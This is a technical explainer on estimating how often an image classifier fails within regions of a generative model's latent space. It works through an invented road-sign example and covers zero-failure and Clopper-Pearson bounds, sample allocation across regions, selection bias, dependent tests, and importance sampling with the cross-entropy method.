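# Estimating failure probabilities for regions of a generative model's latent space

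## What is the failure probability of a latent region?

A generative model is a neural network that learns from a collection of examples, such as photographs of road signs, and produces new examples that resemble them. Software testers use generative models to make test inputs for other neural networks. The model turns a list of random numbers into an image, the network under test classifies the image, and the tester checks the answer. Because the random numbers come from a known probability distribution, the tester can also estimate how probable a failure is, either overall or within one part of the space of possible random numbers.

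Safety engineers need such figures. A carmaker that promises a vehicle ten times safer than a human driver has to connect that promise to the error rates of single components, such as traffic-sign classifiers (Speth, Jasper and colleagues, 2025, *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*).

### From random numbers to images

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is a generative model made of two networks that are trained together. The encoder turns an image into a mean and a spread for each number in a short list. The decoder rebuilds the image from a list sampled using those means and spreads. Training penalises the difference between the original and rebuilt images. It also penalises the distance between the encoder's output and a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, taken independently for each number.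 *Input Distribution Coverage* (Dola, Dwyer and Soffa, 2023) relies on this second penalty because it gives the space of lists a known distribution.

After training, the tester discards the encoder and draws a list of numbers, called the latent vector, from a standard normal distribution, called the latent density. The decoder, now called the generator, turns this vector into an image. The distribution of the resulting images is the generated distribution. In Speth and colleagues' work, each sign image has 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 values, while each latent vector has 16.

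Other generative models have latent vectors. *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers* (Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed, 2022) uses a generative adversarial network, which learns to generate images without an encoder. A diffusion model produces its output by removing noise step by step, and *How Molecular Generative Models Organize Molecular Identity* (2026) treats the starting noise as a latent space, alongside that of a VAE.

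A plain VAE generates images without labels, so a person has to label each one. A class-conditional generator takes the label as a second input, so a tester can request a stop sign and, if training went well, get one. *Manifold-based Test Generation for Image Classifiers* (Byun, Vijayakumar and colleagues, 2020) builds a complete test loop with such a generator. The program picks a class uniformly at random, draws a latent vector, generates the image and runs the classifier. The program counts a failure if the classifier's answer differs from the requested class.

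### Mass, conditional probability and the total

A region R is a subset of latent space that the tester treats as one test class, such as a box that confines each latent variable to an interval. The region mass m(R) is the probability that a draw from the latent density lands in R. The conditional failure probability p(R) is the probability that the tested network fails, given that the draw lands in R. Their product m(R) × p(R) is the joint probability that a draw lands in R and causes a failure.

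If the regions do not overlap and together cover the whole space, every failure falls in exactly one of them, and the joint probabilities add up to the total:

P(failure) = Σ m(R) × p(R), summed over all regions.

The rest of this report uses an invented example. A classifier reads road signs, and a tester has divided the latent space of a sign generator into four regions. Samples from region A mostly show clean signs in daylight. Samples from B show signs in duller light, those from C show faded or partly hidden signs, and those from D show dark, blurred signs.

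| Region | Region mass | Conditional failure probability | Joint probability | Share of all failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.0001 | 0.00007 | 4% |
| B | 0.20 | 0.001 | 0.00020 | 12% |
| C | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00090 | 54% |
| D | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00050 | 30% |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.00167 | 100% |

The classifier fails on 0.00167 of all draws, or about one in 600. Region D has the highest conditional failure probability, 0.05, which is five times that of C, but C produces more of the failures because draws land there nine times as often. Anyone trying to reduce the overall rate should therefore start with C, while the probability for D is the one needed to decide whether the car may rely on the classifier in the dark. The plain average of the four conditional probabilities, 0.0153, is useful for neither purpose, and it is about nine times the overall rate because it counts D as heavily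 as A.

Formal verification uses the same sum. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) splits the input space into non-overlapping pieces and tries to prove each one entirely safe or entirely unsafe, so that its conditional failure probability is exactly 0 or 1. The total mass of the proven-safe pieces is a lower bound on the probability of safe behaviour. The algorithm keeps subdividing the undecided pieces, which account for the remaining uncertainty, until their combined mass drops below a chosen threshold. Estimating each p(R) by sampling instead takes less computation but leaves statistical error in every term of the sum.

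With a class-conditional generator, the tester can also fix the class and let the latent vector range over the whole space. This gives a failure probability per class, such as the share of generated stop signs that the classifier gets wrong. A class's failure probability averages over regions and a region's averages over classes, so each can hide differences that the other shows. If every sign class in the example had an overall failure probability of 0.00167, the classes would all look equally good, although region D's failure probability is thirty times higher. Similarly, D's 0.05 could be the mean of 0.01 on stop signs and 0.09 on speed limits, if the tester generates equal numbers of both. With nine stop signs for every speed limit, D's failure probability would be 0.018, even though the classifier is the same.

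A region's failure probability depends on the assumed mix of classes, and a class's failure probability depends on the assumed probability masses of the regions. A tester who needs to know how the classifier handles dark speed-limit signs has to estimate the failure probability for that combination of region and class separately.

### Cutting latent space into equal shares

Regions A to D were chosen arbitrarily. *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance* (Byun and Rayadurgam, 2020) describes a mechanical way to form regions, which is to cut the range of each latent variable into k sections of equal probability and treat every combination of sections as one cell. For a standard normal variable and k = 3, the cuts fall at about −0.43 and +0.43, and each section holds a third of the probability. Ten such variables give 3 to the power 10, or 59,049 cells. Because the latent density treats the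 variables as independent, each cell has a mass of exactly 1/59,049, about 0.000017. With equal masses, the total failure probability is the mean of the cells' conditional failure probabilities. Larger regions are unions of cells. Region D, with its mass of 0.01, would take about 590 of them.

Byun and Rayadurgam instead wanted to measure how thoroughly a set of test images exercises a network, so they encoded the images and counted the cells the images reached. Dividing each of 8 variables into 3 sections gave 6,561 cells, and the training images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, reached 88.8% of them. MNIST has 60,000 training images, or roughly nine per cell. If the encoded images were spread over the cells as evenly as the latent density is, we would expect about one empty cell, but there were more than 700. Some of this gap probably comes from the encoding, since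 Byun and Rayadurgam kept only the mean for each image and dropped the spread. Even so, a cell's mass under the latent density is clearly not the share of training images that fall in it.

The follow-up paper, *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks* (Byun, Rayadurgam and Heimdahl, 2021), notes that training does not make the encoded data match the normal curve perfectly and leaves correlations between the variables. It therefore places the cuts so that each section of a variable holds an equal share of the training data. The cells still hold unequal shares, because correlated variables favour some combinations over others. A cell's mass under the latent density is also no longer always 1/59,049. It is now the product of ten interval probabilities, which is easy to compute but varies from cell to cell.

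Dola and colleagues object that the full set of combinations is intractable, and they estimate its size at around 10^81 for several of their datasets. They also point out that VAEs often learn noise dimensions, which are latent variables with no visible effect on the image. Noise dimensions don't distort a sum of probabilities, but each one multiplies the number of cells by k without adding new images.

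Their remedy, which the test generator *CIT4DNN* also applies to latent space, comes from combinatorial testing. It covers every combination of sections for small groups of variables instead of for the full set. For pairs among ten variables with three sections each, there are 405 combinations to cover. This is a sensible way to get varied tests, but the probabilities of these combinations can't be added to get a total, because the combinations overlap and every latent vector belongs to 45 of them. A tester who wants a total needs regions that don't overlap, which in practice means a few coarse ones.

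Boxes in latent space may not separate good images from bad ones. Le Coz and colleagues plotted generated digits in three successive latent spaces of their network. Correctly and wrongly classified images were mixed together in the first space, where the normally distributed vectors enter, but were separated in the two deeper spaces, which the network computes from the first. The first space has a known density, so the mass of any box follows from a formula, but if failures are scattered all through it, the boxes may hardly differ in their conditional failure probabilities. Regions in the deeper spaces would distinguish failures better, but the tester would have to estimate their masses by sampling.

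### What the number refers to

Everything so far is a probability under the latent density, which the designers of the generator chose because it is easy to sample. Reliability engineers start from the system's use instead. The operational profile describes how often each kind of input occurs when the system is in real operation. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, write it as a probability density Op(x) over all inputs x, and define the probability of misclassification per random input as

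λ = ∫ I(x) Op(x) dx,

where I(x) is 1 if the network misclassifies x and 0 otherwise. In words, λ is the long-run fraction of wrong answers when inputs arrive independently and as often as they do in operation. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) has the same definition for discrete inputs, and treats a careful description of the input probabilities as a key requirement when engineers define the conditions a system is meant to operate in.

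Dong and colleagues then split the inputs into small cells and compute the same kind of sum as before, but they weight each cell by its share of operation (its operational frequency) instead of by region mass. On a synthetic set of two-dimensional points with 62,500 cells, the plain average of the cells' failure probabilities was 0.0030, while the average weighted by their estimated operational profile was 0.0049, with the same classifier and cells. The 0.00167 in the sign example is a misclassification probability in Dong and colleagues' sense only if real signs fall into A, B, C and D in the proportions 70, 20, 9 and 1, and if the generated images fairly represent real ones.

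An estimate of any of these probabilities therefore needs a sampler, an oracle and a statement of which distribution the number refers to.

The sampler has to draw from the stated density or correct for the difference. This is easy for a box in a standard normal latent space. For each variable, the tester picks a number uniformly between the cumulative probabilities at the two ends of the interval, then applies the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. Every draw lands in the box with the right distribution, but if failures are rare there, estimating their probability can still take a very large number of draws. Many published failure rates come from a different kind of sampling. By default, Speth and colleagues draw starting vectors uniformly between −1 and 1 in each of their 16 variables, a box that holds only about 0.2% of the standard normal's mass. From each starting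 point they follow the classifier's gradient towards images it finds harder. Their classifier failed on about 8% of the starting images and on 76% after the search. By class, the search produced 1,997 failures in 2,000 attempts on the "bicycles crossing" sign and a failure rate of 2.6% on "no entry". The rates after the search are good evidence about which signs are fragile, but they are not conditional failure probabilities, because the search is designed to find failures.

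The oracle decides the correct output for each input, and so whether the network failed. With a class-conditional generator, the requested label is an easy oracle to obtain, but the generator can make mistakes too. When Byun and Rayadurgam had people inspect 1,000 apparent failures on generated digits, 663 were real failures, and the rest were mislabelled or too ambiguous for a human to read. In cells that contain no labelled data, Dong and colleagues use a vote among the tested network's own predictions as the oracle. If the network gets every input in such a cell wrong in the same way, the vote picks the wrong label and the method counts no failures. They rule this out by assuming that the network beats random guessing in every cell, but that assumption is untested in cells without labelled data.

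A claim about failure probability has to specify the distribution of inputs. The digit classifier in Byun and Rayadurgam's experiment misclassified 0.85% of the validation images. On generated images, it disagreed with the requested label 1,000 times in 300,256, or 0.33%, and the rate falls to 0.22% if only the failures that people accepted are counted. The validation images are handwritten digits, while the generated ones are a particular decoder's outputs for standard normal vectors, with each digit equally likely. Neither distribution matches the mail in a sorting office, where some digits are more common than others.

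A complete claim for the sign classifier would be that if we draw a latent vector from the standard normal distribution, pick a sign class uniformly at random, and generate an image with this generator, the probability that this classifier's answer differs from the requested class is 0.00167.

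## How many plain samples does a region need?

In plain Monte Carlo estimation, the tester draws inputs at random from the stated distribution, runs the network on each one and reports the fraction that fail. For the conditional failure probability of a region, the draws have to come from the latent density restricted to that region. For a box, the inverse normal method from the previous section does this. If Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal and U is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, a variable confined to the interval from a to b gets the value

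z = Φ⁻¹(Φ(a) + U × (Φ(b) − Φ(a))).

For the middle third of a variable, where Φ runs from 0.333 to 0.667, U = 0.25 gives Φ⁻¹(0.417), so z = −0.21.

If the region is a union of boxes that do not overlap, the tester first picks a box with probability proportional to its mass and then draws a vector inside it. For an irregular region, the simplest method is to draw from the whole latent density and discard the vectors that fall outside the region. About 99 of every 100 vectors would miss region D in the sign example, but they take almost no compute because they never reach the generator or the classifier.

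### Relative error

Suppose the tester makes N draws and K of them fail. If each draw fails independently with probability p, then K has a binomial distribution:

P(K = k) = C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ,

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k draws out of N. The estimate K/N equals p on average, and its standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)/N). Dividing by p gives the relative error:

√((1 − p)/(Np)).

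For small p, the relative error is close to one over the square root of the expected number of failures, so a relative error of 10% takes about 100 failures, however rare they are. In the sign example, a 10% relative error takes 1,900 samples in region D, 9,900 in C, 99,900 in B and 999,900 in A.

Generating a million samples can be quick. Byun and Rayadurgam generated 300,256 digits in about six minutes on a desktop computer, and the 1,000 apparent failures among them give the failure rate with a relative error of about 3%. People then took 28 minutes to inspect those failures. But the digit images were tiny, and a generator of realistic road scenes is far slower. For a region like A, an exact value is rarely worth the time anyway, because the tester mostly wants to know that the failure probability is below some limit.

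### A run without failures

If the true failure probability were q, the chance of N passes in a row would be (1 − q)ᴺ. Setting this equal to a small number α and solving for q gives the zero-failure bound:

(1 − q)ᴺ = α, so q = 1 − α^(1/N).

If N plain samples from a region contain no failures, the tester can claim with confidence 1 − α that the failure probability p is at most q = 1 − α^(1/N), because a network with a higher failure probability would produce such a clean run less than a fraction α of the time. Solving for N gives the number of clean samples needed for a given limit q, N = ln α / ln(1 − q). For a limit of 0.001, this is 2,995 samples at 95% confidence and 4,603 at 99%. At 95% confidence, the bound is close to 3/N.

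Nuclear engineers used this calculation before anyone applied it to neural networks. *Some conservative stopping rules for the operational testing of safety-critical software* (Littlewood and Wright, 1997) describes the software that shuts down a British reactor in an emergency. The target was a failure probability of 0.001 per demand. Showing this with 99% confidence requires 4,603 demands without a failure, and the operator agreed to a test of 5,000 simulated demands with no failures.

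As Salako and Zhao (2022) explain in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, a classical 95% confidence statement means that software worse than the bound has at most a 5% chance of passing every test. This describes the test procedure, and is different from a 95% probability that this particular network is good enough.

The test can also reject good networks. Region A's failure probability is 0.0001, a tenth of the limit, but 2,995 draws from A would contain at least one failure about 26% of the time. The tester needs a bound that still works when the sample contains failures.

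### The Clopper-Pearson bound

With K failures in N samples, the Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the failure probability u at which K or fewer failures would have probability exactly α. Statistical software computes it as the 1 − α quantile of a beta distribution with parameters K + 1 and N − K. For K = 0, the bound reduces to the zero-failure formula. *Double Down on Defense* (2026), a paper on systems that match images by their fingerprints, gives the corresponding lower bound on the probability of a given answer. A tester can get u by applying that lower bound to the passes and subtracting the result from 1.

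One failure in 2,995 samples gives an estimate of 0.00033 and a 95% upper bound of 0.00158. Three failures give an estimate of 0.0010 and a bound of 0.0026. With 100 failures, the bound is only about 18% above the estimate.

Showing with 95% confidence that a region's failure probability is at most 0.001 takes 4,742 samples if one of them fails. At 99% confidence, Littlewood and Wright's figures are 6,636 samples with one failure and 18,779 with nine.

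Counting passes and failures loses information, because a sign that the classifier barely got right counts the same as an easy one. *CC-Cert* (Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues, 2021) instead uses a failure score, a continuous measure of how close the network is to failing. It applies random rotations, shifts or brightness changes to one image and records the largest change in any class probability as the score. The classifier's answer cannot flip while the score stays below half the gap between its top two class probabilities. The method uses the sample mean of an exponential function of the score to compute an upper bound on the probability of a flip.

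A sample mean can fall below the true mean, which makes the bound too low. Pautov and colleagues therefore compute 30 bounds from 200 samples each, take the largest and divide it by 0.9. Their theorem then puts the chance of an underestimate below 10⁻¹⁴, if the exponential's standard deviation is about as large as its mean. If the standard deviation were ten times the mean, the same formula would guarantee only that the chance is below 55%. The tester can't be sure which case applies, because the standard deviation depends on rare large scores that the samples may have missed. The Clopper-Pearson bound needs no such condition, because the number of failures in independent runs is binomial for any network. With the same 6,000 runs and no failures, it would give an upper limit of 0.0005 on the failure probability at 95% confidence.

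### Many regions at once

At 2,995 samples for each of the 59,049 cells in the ten-variable grid, a tester needs about 177 million.

Byun and Rayadurgam's digit generator would take about two and a half days to produce 177 million images. A person checking them at their rate of 1.7 seconds per image would need more than nine years without a break.

Most cells would probably not have failure-free samples either. At the generated digits' failure rate of 0.33%, an average cell would have about ten failures in 2,995 samples.

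When each region has its own 95% bound, the probability that all the bounds hold can be much lower than 95%. If 100 regions all have failure probabilities just above 0.001, each has a 5% chance of passing the 2,995-sample test. On average about five will pass, and the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. The usual correction relies on the fact that the probability of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual error probabilities (the union bound). To keep the total at or below 5% across 100 regions, the tester allows each a 0.05% chance of error. The zero-failure formula then requires 7,598 samples per region, or about 760,000 in all. Because draws in different regions are independent, the tester could use the exact product of probabilities instead of the sum, but that saves only 26 samples per region.

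For the guarantee to hold in all 59,049 cells at once, the requirement rises to 13,975 samples per cell, or 825 million in total. The number per cell grows only with the logarithm of the number of cells, so the total is large mainly because there are so many cells.

A tester who only wants a bound on the total failure probability does not need to sample each region separately. If 2,995 draws from the whole latent density produce no failures, they support a bound of 0.001 on the total. Bounding each of 100 regions jointly at 0.001 supports the same total but takes about 250 times as many samples. The extra samples are useful only for making a separate claim about each region, and some regions can have looser limits than others. A limit of 0.01 takes 299 samples with no failures at 95% confidence, and in a region with a mass of 0.01 it caps the contribution to the total at 0.0001.

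### Dividing a fixed budget

With a fixed number of samples, the tester has to decide how many go to each region. The estimated total is the sum of mass times estimated failure probability, and its variance is the sum of m(R)² p(R)(1 − p(R))/n(R), where n(R) is the number of samples in region R. Neyman allocation, which Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, minimizes this variance by making n(R) proportional to mass times standard deviation, or m(R) × √(p(R)(1 − p(R))). The table applies three allocations to the sign example, with 10,000 samples in all.

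| Allocation | A | B | C | D | Relative error of the total | Relative error for D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to mass | 7,000 | 2,000 | 900 | 100 | 24% | 44% |
| Equal | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 16% | 9% |
| Neyman | 2,862 | 2,585 | 3,662 | 891 | 15% | 15% |

Allocating samples in proportion to mass does hardly better here than sampling the whole space without regions, which gives an error of 24.5%. Proportional allocation puts 70% of the samples in a region that produces 4% of the failures. Equal allocation comes within about a percentage point of the best possible error on the total and does much better for region D.

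Under any allocation, the tester must multiply each region's failure rate by its mass before adding. Without that step, equal allocation gives the misleading plain average of 0.0153 again. *Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026), a comparison of ways to choose tests for models that work on program code, uses simple random sampling as its baseline because the raw rate is then an unbiased estimate. Strategies that favour some inputs need a correction for the inputs' unequal chances of selection.

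Neyman allocation is hard to use in practice because it depends on the failure probabilities the tester is trying to find. *Stratified Sampling for Quasi-Probability Decompositions* (2026), which applies the same formulas to quantum computing, uses proportional allocation instead because it depends only on the masses, which are known exactly. *TS-Neyman* (2026) estimates the standard deviations during sampling, starting with a small pilot sample in every region.

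Pilots are unreliable when failures are rare. A pilot of 100 samples in region A has a 99% chance of showing no failures. The estimated standard deviation is then zero, and the formula allocates no more samples to the region. A cautious tester could use the pilot's upper bound on the failure probability instead of the estimate, but after 100 samples the upper bounds for the big regions are all a few per cent, so the allocation ends up close to proportional again.

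The tester can also guess the variance from the classifier's confidence. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* (2019) groups inputs by confidence, on the assumption that accuracy varies more where confidence is low. The method did much worse when the classifier fitted the operational data badly, which is when a tester most needs the estimate. If the tester must report both a total and separate claims about regions, equal allocation seems a sensible default until the tester has seen a fair number of failures.

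### Regions drawn around failures

So far the tester has fixed the regions before sampling. Often, though, the tester sees a cluster of failures in latent space and draws a box around it. The failure rate of the existing samples inside that box will be too high, because the tester chose the box for its failures. If the box is so tight that it contains only three failures and no other samples, the rate is 100%.

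The same error arises with a fixed list of regions if the tester picks the worst one. Suppose 100 regions each have a failure probability of 0.001, and the tester draws 1,000 samples from each. The regions will average one failure each, but there is an 85% chance that at least one will show four or more. That region's estimated failure probability will be at least 0.004, and even its 95% lower bound will be at least 0.0014, above the true value. Picking the best region is more dangerous. About 37 of the 100 regions will show no failures, and a tester who reports only those will make the network look better than it is.

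The remedy is to select a region with one set of samples and measure its failure rate with another. *Double Down on Defense* follows the same rule, which it takes from earlier work on certifying classifiers. It adds random noise to an input many times to find which of two answers is more common, then draws an independent set of noise samples to bound the probability of that answer. For latent regions, the tester keeps the box, draws new vectors inside it with the inverse normal formula and counts the failures again. The tester uses the old samples, including any found by a gradient search like that of Speth and colleagues, only to decide where to look.

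Alternatively, the tester can fix 100 regions in advance and compute bounds that hold jointly at 95%. The bound for whichever region looks worst or best is then still valid. These bounds don't cover a box drawn freehand afterward, so that box needs fresh samples.

### When to stop

The binomial formulas assume that the tester fixed N in advance. A tester who instead stops at the first failure and reports one divided by the number of draws will overestimate the failure probability on average. If the true probability is 0.001, the average estimate is 0.0069, about seven times too high. This bias shrinks if the tester waits for more failures. Byun and Rayadurgam sampled until they had 1,000 failures, and correcting for the bias changes their rate by about 0.1%.

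Extending a failed test raises the chance of wrongly passing a network. Suppose a tester plans 2,995 samples to show with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.001, sees one failure, and continues to 4,742 samples, the number that supports the same limit with one failure allowed. Either plan is valid at 95% confidence if the tester chooses it beforehand. Switching to the second plan after the first fails gives a network with a failure probability of 0.001 a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%. The tester should either commit to 4,742 samples from the start, with one failure allowed, or calculate the error of the combined plan.

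Rerunning the test with new random numbers until it passes is worse still. Littlewood and Wright point out that any system will eventually pass a test of 4,603 demands if the tester repeats it often enough. The digit generator can produce 2,995 draws in under four seconds, and a network that fails twice as often as the limit allows would take about 400 attempts to pass, or roughly 24 minutes.

In the reactor case, the engineers would fix the fault behind each failure and test again. Littlewood and Wright calculated how long the next test should be, taking the earlier results into account. If the failure comes on demand 1,000, the repaired system needs 5,635 further clean demands, more than the original test. If the failure comes on demand 4,602, the system needs only 2,033. The calculation gives no credit for the repair but assumes that it did no harm. That assumption is doubtful for a neural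 network, because retraining can change every weight, and samples from before the change are then weak evidence about the new network. Restarting the count from zero is safer, provided that the tester also reports the earlier failed tests.

### Independence, and doubt about it

Operational tests are often not independent. For example, successive video frames of one road sign tend to pass or fail together. Latent vectors from a random number generator are independent for practical purposes, which is an advantage of testing with generated inputs. Testers lose this advantage if they choose each latent vector near the previous one, as gradient searches do.

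Salako and Zhao measure the damage with a model of dependent tests that has two parameters: x, the probability of failure, and λ, the probability that a failure is followed by another failure. The probability of n passes in a row is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹.

With independent tests, λ equals x, and a network with x = 0.001 has a 5% chance of passing all 2,995 tests. That chance rises to 22% at λ = 0.5 and 74% at λ = 0.9. At λ = 1 the network either passes every test or fails every test, so it has a 99.9% chance of passing them all, however many there are.

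Salako and Zhao let the assessor be unsure of λ instead of assuming a value for it. They use Bayesian inference, in which the assessor starts with a probability distribution over the unknown quantities (the prior) and updates it on the test results. The assessor states only a few beliefs, and the method conservatively uses the prior consistent with them that gives the least confidence in the bound. In their example, the bound is 0.0001, and the assessor assigns a 5% probability to the tests being positively dependent and another 5% to their being negatively dependent.

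As clean tests accumulate, the assessor's confidence at first rises almost as it would under independence, then peaks and falls towards zero. It falls because a very long clean run is unlikely for any independent network with a failure probability above zero, but remains likely for an unreliable network whose tests all come out the same way. The 5% doubt eventually outweighs everything else. Doubt about negative dependence has almost no effect.

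*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) applies the same approach to claims about future runs, which may also depend on one another.

Even if samples are independent, conservative claims require a lot of evidence. A 99% bound of 0.001 leaves a 1% chance that the failure probability is higher, and if the assessor has no idea how much higher, the worst case is a network that always fails. The probability of failure on the next draw is then up to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.011, eleven times the bound. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) formalize this kind of reasoning in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* and call it "very unforgiving" until the assessor has extensive evidence of failure-free operation.

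Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, calculate how many test demands an assessor needs before the probability that the next 46 demands all succeed is about 99%. An assessor whose prior treats every failure probability between 0 and 1 as equally likely needs 4,602 demands without a failure. If the assessor commits only to the probabilities that this prior gives to three broad ranges, and takes the worst case within them, the requirement rises to 46,861, or 52,320 if one demand fails. These figures assume independent tests, and Salako and Muhammad note that small departures from independence can matter a great deal.

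Drawing fresh latent vectors independently does not remove all of the doubt about dependence that Salako and Zhao raise. They also consider causes that affect every test at once, such as inputs that are all too easy or an oracle that misses failures. If the generator turns most of region D into nearly identical, readable signs, thousands of independent draws will pass for the same reason. More draws from that generator will not reveal the problem, so the tester has to look at a random sample of the passing images as well as the failures.

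## How does importance sampling estimate rare failures in latent space?

In plain sampling, nearly all draws produce inputs that the network handles correctly. In region A of the sign example, a 10% relative error requires 999,900 samples, of which only about 100 would be failures. Importance sampling draws latent vectors from an altered density, the proposal distribution, under which failures are more common. It then weights each draw to correct for the alteration.

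### The weighted estimator

Let f(z) be the latent density and q(z) the proposal density. Let I(z) be 1 if the network fails on the input generated from z, and 0 otherwise. The failure probability under the latent density is

P = ∫ I(z) f(z) dz.

Multiplying and dividing by q(z) leaves the value unchanged:

P = ∫ I(z) [f(z) / q(z)] q(z) dz.

The right-hand side is the average of I(z) × w(z) over draws from q, where w(z) = f(z)/q(z) is the importance weight. The tester therefore makes N draws from q and computes

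P̂ = (1/N) Σ I(zᵢ) w(zᵢ).

If a failing vector is ten times as likely under the proposal as under the latent density, it counts as a tenth of a failure. The estimate equals P on average for any proposal that is above zero wherever a failure can occur. Its variance is

(1/N) × [∫ I(z) f(z)²/q(z) dz − P²].

The integral is the second moment of the weighted failures, meaning the average of their squares. It becomes large if q is tiny at some failing vectors that are fairly likely under f, so a badly chosen proposal can do worse than plain sampling.

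The ideal proposal is q\*(z) = I(z) f(z)/P, which is the latent density restricted to the failing vectors and rescaled. Every draw from it fails and has a weight of exactly P, so a single draw would give the exact answer, as Renganathan and Booth (2026) prove in *Surrogate-Guided Adaptive Importance Sampling for Failure Probability Estimation*. Nobody can use this proposal directly, because writing it down requires P and the complete set of failures, so practical methods all try to approximate it.

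### Why the weights are exact

Computing a weight takes only the two densities at the latent vector the tester has just drawn. For a standard normal latent density and a normal proposal shifted to the mean μ, the weight is exp(|μ|²/2 − μ·z). The tester never has to work back from an image to its latent vector or compute how probable an image is. The second calculation would be impossible for the sign decoder of Speth and colleagues, which turns 16 numbers into 12,288 pixel values. Its images lie on a surface of at most 16 dimensions in pixel space, so they have no density over the pixels.

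If the generator uses other random inputs, such as a class label, the tester can draw them from their usual distribution, and their probabilities cancel out of the ratio. If the tester also changes the class mix, each weight must be multiplied by the class's assumed probability divided by the probability of drawing it. For example, if the claim assumes ten equally likely classes but the tester draws stop signs half the time, each stop sign's weight is multiplied by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2.

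The weights are exact only for the density in their numerator, which here is the latent density. With enough draws, the weighted estimate converges to the same value as plain sampling from that density. If dark signs are more common on real roads than the mass of region D implies, both methods converge to the same wrong failure probability for real roads, and importance sampling does so with fewer draws.

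### A failure beyond four standard deviations

Suppose a network fails whenever one standard normal latent variable z exceeds 4. The probability of failure is 0.0000317, so plain sampling needs about 3.2 million draws to estimate it with a 10% relative error.

Suppose the tester now draws z from a normal distribution centred at 4, again with standard deviation 1. About half the draws fail. The weight is exp(8 − 4z), which is 0.000335 at z = 4 and 0.0000061 at z = 5. For a proposal centred at a, the second moment is exactly exp(a²) × (1 − Φ(4 + a)). At a = 4 this is 5.5 times P², so the relative variance of one draw is 4.5, and a 10% error takes about 450 draws.

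| Centre of the proposal | Draws for a 10% relative error |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain sampling) | 3.2 million |
| 3 | 930 |
| 4 | 450 |
| 5 | 710 |
| 6 | 3,200 |

The number of samples needed rises again if the proposal's centre moves well past 4. A proposal centred at 6 rarely produces failures just above 4, where most of the failure probability lies, and the few it produces there get large weights.

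The proposal's width also matters, because if its standard deviation is below about 0.71, its tail falls so fast that f²/q grows without limit and the variance is infinite. If the network also failed below −4, a proposal centred at 4 would give an estimate of about half the true probability. The section on confidence bounds discusses this problem.

### One region at a time

To estimate the conditional failure probability of a region R, the tester counts only the draws that land in R and divides by the region mass:

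p̂(R) = (1/(N m(R))) Σ I(zᵢ) w(zᵢ), summed over the draws in R.

If R is the region z > 3 in the example, its mass is 0.00135 and the conditional failure probability is 0.0000317/0.00135, or 2.3%. Dividing by a known constant doesn't change the relative error, so the same 450 draws are enough, whereas plain sampling inside the region would need about 4,200. Truncating the proposal at z = 3, so that every draw lands in the region, reduces the number needed to about 360.

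The ideal proposal for a region R is the latent density restricted to the failing vectors inside R, so each region needs its own proposal. A proposal aimed at all the sign classifier's failures would put 54% of its draws in region C and 4% in region A, because the failures occur in those proportions.

For an irregular region, the tester can estimate the probability mass with little compute from plain latent draws. Another option is the self-normalized estimator, which divides the sum of the failures' weights by the sum of all the weights in the region. It works even when the tester knows the density only up to a constant factor, but it is a poor choice here. Over the whole space, the weights have an expected value of 1, but with a proposal centred at 4, that average depends on draws near 0, which occur about once in 30,000 draws. In a run of 450 draws, the average weight will usually fall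 far below 1, making the self-normalized estimate several times too high.

### Effective sample size

Weighted draws are worth fewer than their number suggests, because a few large weights can dominate the sum. The usual measure is the effective sample size:

n = (Σ w)² / Σ w².

If all the weights are equal, n is the number of draws. If one weight dwarfs the rest, n is close to 1.

The tester should compute the effective sample size over the failing draws, since only they enter the estimate. In the example, 450 draws give about 225 failures, which are equivalent to about 82 equally weighted ones. Over all the draws, the same formula gives a long-run value of one effective sample per 8.9 million draws, even though the failure estimate is good. The proposal is excellent for finding failures above 4 but unsuitable for averaging over the whole latent density.

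### The cross-entropy method

In the example, the tester knew where the failures were. The cross-entropy method finds a proposal when the tester does not. It starts from a family of densities, such as normal distributions, and looks for the member closest to the ideal proposal. The measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence

D(q\*‖q) = average of ln(q\*(z)/q(z)) over draws from q\*.

Minimizing this is the same as maximizing Σ I(zᵢ) w(zᵢ) ln q(zᵢ) over the proposal's parameters. For a normal proposal with a fixed spread, the solution is the weighted average of the failing vectors. But the first batch may contain no failures, so the method moves toward failures in stages, using a failure score that falls to zero at the point of failure. For the sign classifier, this could be the requested class's score minus the highest score of any other class.

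1. Draw a batch from the current proposal, starting with the latent density itself.
2. Run the network on each draw and compute the failure scores.
3. Set a temporary threshold so that a chosen share of the batch, say the worst 10%, counts as failures. Do not go past the true threshold.
4. Compute the weights of those draws and refit the proposal to them.
5. Repeat until the temporary threshold reaches the true one, then make fresh draws and compute the weighted estimate.

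Ignoring sampling noise, the worst 10% of the first batch in the example lies above 1.28 and averages 1.76. A proposal centred at 1.76 has its own top 10% above 3.04. The weighted average of those draws is 3.32, which becomes the centre for the third batch. The top 10% of that batch lies above 4.60, past the true threshold of 4, so the method uses 4 instead and centres the final proposal at 4.23. That proposal also needs about 450 draws for a 10% error. With batches of 1,000, the whole procedure takes about 3,450 draws.

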